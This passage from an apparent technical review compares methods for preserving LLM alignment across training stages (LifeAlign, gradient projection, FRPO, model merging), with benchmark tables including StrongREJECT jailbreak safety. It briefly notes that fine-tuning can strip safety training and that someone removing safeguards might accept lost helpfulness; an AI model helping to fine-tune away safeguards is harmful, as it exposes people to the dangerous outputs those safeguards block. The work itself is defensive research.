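| One model per task | – | – | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| All tasks at once | – | – | 57.0 | – |

L2P had the best BWT but the worst final score because it learned little from each task initially. It scored only about 31.3 on a typical task just after training on it, compared with 54.8 for a model trained on one task alone, and it later gained only about three points.

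LifeAlign learned new tasks about as well as replay or EWC, but it kept what it had learned. Its final score was about the same as joint training's. O-LoRA's result is odd because, just after each stage, it scored well above a model trained on the same task alone.

Li and colleagues' ablation, which removed parts of the method, shows where the improvement came from. The starting row must still include replay, since its final score matches the replay baseline's.

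| Method | BWT | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | −7.0 | 49.1 |
| Replay and focal loss | −4.5 | 51.8 |
| Replay, trimming and overlap scaling | 0.0 | 55.6 |
| All of these | +1.3 | 57.4 |

Changing the weight updates helped more than changing the loss. The ablation removed trimming and overlap scaling together, so it doesn't show which helped more.

LifeAlign's advantage over replay also depended on the model. Its final score was 8.3 points higher with Qwen, 3.5 points higher with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and only 0.7 points higher with a Mistral model, which still had a BWT of −1.7. Anthropic's helpfulness data comes directly after its harmlessness data in the sequence, but averages over all the tasks don't show what happened to harmlessness at that point.

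### Halving the overlap can also halve useful transfer

An update can overlap with an earlier one by reinforcing it or by reversing it, but Li and colleagues describe the overlapping part as conflicting with earlier learning. If the earlier change pointed along the positive first axis, a new change of (2, 1) continues it and a change of (−2, 1) undoes it. LifeAlign halves the first number in both cases. For objectives as similar as instruction-following and honesty in UltraFeedback, this could discard much of the positive transfer.

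The researchers' own tests of λ are consistent with this concern. Performance peaked at 0.5 and was lower near 0, the value that removes the overlap completely. So the overlap seems to contain something useful for the new task, the old ones or both. Li and colleagues argue that performance declines at high values because these constrain new learning too much. This seems backwards, because a λ of 1 leaves the trimmed update unchanged.

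### Projecting each gradient

LifeAlign adjusts the weights after a stage has finished, while gradient projection adjusts every training step. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses projection to protect general abilities during safety training. Its method, Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), works as follows:

1. Choose a small set of examples for each ability to protect. The researchers used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.
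2. Every few steps, compute the gradient of the loss on a batch from each set.
3. Convert these gradients into perpendicular vectors of length one, *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> and so on, by subtracting from each gradient whatever it shares with the ones before it.
4. Subtract from every safety gradient *g* its component along each of these vectors, and update the model with what remains.

$$\tilde{g} = g - \sum_j (g \cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

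If *g* is (3, 4) and the only protected direction is (1, 0), the method updates the model using (0, 4). The researchers prove that, for very small steps, this is the fastest way to reduce the safety loss without changing the losses on the protected examples. Like LifeAlign's scaling, the method also removes changes that would have helped.

The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO on 10,000 safety pairs. StrongREJECT measures safety under jailbreak attempts, IFEval measures instruction following, and HHH tests whether a model identifies the more helpful, honest or harmless answer.

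| Training | StrongREJECT | IFEval | HHH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.6 | 67.3 | 86.6 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 | 77.9 |
| DPO with OGPSA | 85.9 | 63.8 | 83.7 |
| DPO with a LoRA adapter | 87.4 | 59.0 | 85.4 |
| DPO with 10,000 general pairs added | 57.3 | 64.5 | 87.1 |
| DPO, then merging with the starting model | 73.2 | 63.4 | 85.0 |

Projection prevented most of the drop in instruction following but reduced the safety gain. An ordinary LoRA adapter without projection achieved a similar balance on these three tests. Adding as many general pairs as safety pairs removed almost all of the safety gain, so replay can also protect old behaviour while limiting progress on the new objective.

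The paper's headline results are less convincing than they look. They average the relative change on ten benchmarks, and when Llama went through supervised safety training followed by DPO, projection raised the average gain from 19.7% to 33.0%. But SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, accounts for more than all of that increase. After training, the model scored 0.28% on SimpleQA without projection and 3.28% with it. Because the starting model scored only 1.90%, this 3-point difference adds 15.8 points to the average.

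Projection protects only what the chosen examples cover. Qwen scored 1.94% on SimpleQA when the researchers protected only helpfulness, compared with 3.17% when they protected truthfulness. To protect a learned refusal from helpfulness training, a developer would therefore need stored examples of refusals. In one supervised run, projection increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while mixing in general data took 4 hours 5 minutes.

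### Projecting only where objectives conflict

Modular Gradient Surgery, from Cai and colleagues, removes overlap only when it is harmful. It treats each module of the network separately, such as the attention block in one layer. For every pair of objectives with gradients *g*<sub>i</sub> and *g*<sub>j</sub> in a module, it applies the rule

$$\text{if } g_i \cdot g_j < 0: \qquad g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j$$

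It then adds up the adjusted gradients. Suppose that in one module the gradient is (1, 0) for chat and (−1, 1) for mathematics. Their sum is (0, 1), which makes no progress on chat. Projection changes the two gradients to (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and their new sum, (0.5, 1.5), makes progress on both tasks. A method that compared gradients across the whole model might miss this conflict if the gradients agreed strongly in other modules.

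Cai and colleagues used the method to train on chat and mathematics at the same time.

| Method | Llama: chat | Llama: mathematics | Qwen: chat | Qwen: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing | 23.4 | 34.1 | 38.0 | 58.9 |
| Projection across the whole model | 28.5 | 37.3 | 49.4 | 58.7 |
| Projection in each module | 32.8 | 33.5 | 50.6 | 60.0 |

Both kinds of projection improved chat considerably, but modular projection beat whole-model projection by only 0.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen on the average of all benchmarks. When the researchers added instruction following as a third objective, Qwen's overall average was 45.0 with modular projection and 44.6 with plain mixing. The projections took only about 163 seconds in a run of roughly 30 hours, but the method needs memory to hold a separate gradient for each objective.

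It also needs data for every objective in each batch. In sequential training, a developer would have to compute the earlier objective's gradient from stored examples, which is roughly what GEM does. In Li and colleagues' comparison, GEM led to about as much forgetting as unprotected training, and plain replay produced a better final score.

### What projection can add when gradients barely overlap

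Bhandari and colleagues found gradient cosines very close to zero in sequential DPO. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) reports a similar pattern for reinforcement learning on several domains at once. Conflicts clustered in certain modules, but even there the gradients were largely perpendicular. When the cosine is −0.007, projection removes a component only 0.7% as long as the gradient.

Removing such a small component could still help if it pushed the same way for hundreds of steps, but its direction is hard to find. Suppose again that each batch gradient combines a shared signal of length 1 with unrelated noise of length 10. Projecting out the gradient of one old batch then removes only about 1% (1/101) of the later gradient's overlap with the old signal. Averaging the gradients of 100 old batches would reduce the noise to length 1 and raise the share removed to about half.

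Projection may be more useful if conflict develops during training. In the earlier example with two weights, the old loss has no slope at the start, so there is nothing to project out. Once training slightly moves *b*, the weight that the old preference depends on, the old loss slopes along *b*, and a newly computed projection would block further movement. This fits a result from the OGPSA experiments. Qwen scored 3.35% on SimpleQA when the researchers recomputed the protected directions every five steps, but 1.50% when they never updated them, about the same as without projection.

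OGPSA's effects are larger than near-zero cosines would suggest. The main runs trained all the weights instead of an adapter, so the gradients may have overlapped more, but the paper doesn't report how much of each gradient the projection removed. Llama's StrongREJECT score fell along with the damage, so the method may also have helped partly by weakening the safety training. A comparison with ordinary DPO stopped at the same level of safety would show how much the choice of direction matters.

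### Training the first stage to withstand later changes

All these methods need the cooperation of whoever runs the later stage. A company that releases its model's weights can't count on that. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, change the first stage instead. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), looks for a model π that would keep a high reward even after the most damaging change of a limited size:

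$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\pi)\big] \le \rho$$

Here *Q* is any model that later training might produce, and ρ limits its KL divergence from π, averaged over prompts. Later training may therefore change some answers a lot as long as it changes most of them only a little.

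The most damaging *Q* is proportional to π exp(−*r*/λ), which is the standard RLHF solution with the sign of the reward reversed. Substituting it into the objective and dropping a constant leaves

$$\max_{\pi}\ -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]\Big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

In theory ρ determines λ, but Sabbaghi and colleagues choose λ directly. A very large λ gives the ordinary average reward, and a smaller one puts more weight on bad responses.

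Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.8 on dangerous requests. For a second model, 90% of answers are perfect refusals worth 1 and 10% are robbery plans worth 0, so its average reward is higher, at 0.9. With λ at 0.2, FRPO's reward term is 0.80 for the first model but only 0.45 for the second. It penalizes the robbery plans heavily because later training could make them much more common.

### How FRPO changes GRPO

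Sabbaghi and colleagues simplify GRPO's advantage *A*<sub>i</sub> to the reward minus the group's average. Leaving aside the KL penalty and some technical corrections, FRPO replaces the advantage with

$$w_i = \lambda\left(1 - \frac{e^{-A_i/\lambda}}{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} e^{-A_j/\lambda}}\right)$$

where *G* is the number of responses in the group. The next table applies this to groups of eight, with a reward of 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and λ at 0.2.

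| Group | GRPO: each safe response | GRPO: each unsafe response | FRPO: each safe response | FRPO: each unsafe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 safe, 1 unsafe | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.190 | −1.328 |
| 1 safe, 7 unsafe | +0.875 | −0.125 | +0.198 | −0.028 |

GRPO places the same total emphasis on both groups. FRPO places almost seven times as much on the group with a single unsafe response, so it focuses most on removing rare failures. Shapira and colleagues showed that later training barely changes a behaviour that is already close to certain, so this should make the preference more durable. But neither method can penalise a response that it never samples, and if a model writes a robbery plan once in 1,000 answers, a group of eight will rarely include one.

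FRPO uses the same samples as GRPO and, according to its designers, takes no extra computation. But it needs a term that balances the pushes on good and bad responses, because training collapsed into gibberish without it. It also needs a correction for the bias that comes from taking the logarithm of an average over only a few responses. Without this correction, training looked the same, but the model lost more of its safety in later fine-tuning.

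### How well the first stage holds up

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral and Qwen models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either GRPO or FRPO. They then fine-tuned all the weights on Alpaca's ordinary instructions or on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Afterwards, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models and gave less harmful answers. With Mistral, FRPO also kept a higher safety reward across 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate, training length and type of fine-tuning.

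This was not because the models had learned less of the new task. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the Mistral models scored 56.2% on it with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO, and their scores for general knowledge, instruction following and programming were within a point of each other.

The results were less favourable when the later stage was reinforcement learning for helpfulness, the case closest to training on two preferences in sequence. The researchers trained Mistral models with GRPO on 15,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Answers grew longer, including answers to harmful requests, and every model became less safe. Models with a smaller λ in the first stage stayed safer but ended up slightly less helpful. GRPO and four settings of FRPO lay on the same trade-off curve, so FRPO shifted the balance towards safety without improving both objectives.

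The clearest figures are for skills rather than preferences. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model on competition problems, then fine-tuned it on code with a LoRA adapter. The table gives its accuracy on the mathematics test.

| First stage | Before code training | After code training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% |
| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0% | 44.5% |
| FRPO, λ = 4 | 73.2% | 61.0% |
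| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0% | 64.5% |
| FRPO, λ = 1 | 73.0% | 63.1% |
| FRPO, λ = 0.5 | 73.4% | 53.6% |
| FRPO, λ = 0.2 | 73.4% | 59.3% |
| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6% | 54.6% |

With λ at 2, FRPO reduced the loss from 30.7 to 8.5 points, and the model learned to program equally well. The best λ was ten times larger than in the safety experiments. The researchers derive a rule, λ ≈ std(*r*)/√(2ρ), which predicts this difference because rewards varied about ten times as much in mathematics. The rule is only approximate, because the theory measures ρ over whole responses, while the researchers use the divergence per token, which is far smaller for a long answer.

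FRPO is designed to protect only against changes of limited size. In tests, models that moved beyond a KL divergence of about 0.3 per token became much less helpful. A developer who wanted a useful model would probably stop before then, but someone trying to remove the safeguards might accept the loss of helpfulness. FRPO can also be combined with replay. Adding the models' own answers to 5% of the safety prompts during GSM8K training preserved safety further, and FRPO with replay did better than GRPO with replay.

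### Merging models

A developer can also combine two trained models by averaging their weights. The models might be trained for different objectives, or they might be the same model saved before and after a later training stage.

Theory gives little reason to expect much from merging copies of the model. If reward margins change in proportion to the weights, as in the simplest model with shared weights, averaging the weights from before and after the later stage halves that stage's effects. In the Anthropic run where harmlessness training followed helpfulness training, the helpfulness margin would fall by 0.25 instead of 0.50, and the harmlessness margin would rise by 0.49 instead of 0.97. A shorter second stage might achieve much the same result.

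In real models, merging the weights from before and after a training stage sometimes reduces forgetting. In the DPO results for Llama in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, merging the safety-trained model with its starting version recovered 85% of the loss on IFEval and kept 40% of the gain on StrongREJECT. With Qwen, merging kept only 28% of the StrongREJECT gain, and the IFEval score fell slightly further. Harmon and colleagues also found that this kind of merging did not reliably reduce forgetting.

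Merging specialists with equal weights doesn't guarantee them equal influence. Lou and colleagues merged a helpful model with a harmless one, and harmlessness dominated. Cai and colleagues averaged a chat model and a mathematics model, both based on Qwen. The result scored 59.6 on mathematics, close to the specialist's 61.3, but 6.9 on chat, far below the chat specialist's 47.9. Their table lists a creative writing score of −24.8, which is impossible on that test's scale of 0 to 100. They probably swapped it with the WildBench score, which would not affect the average.

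Merging needs no further training, so a developer can try several weightings besides a simple average and test each one on both objectives.
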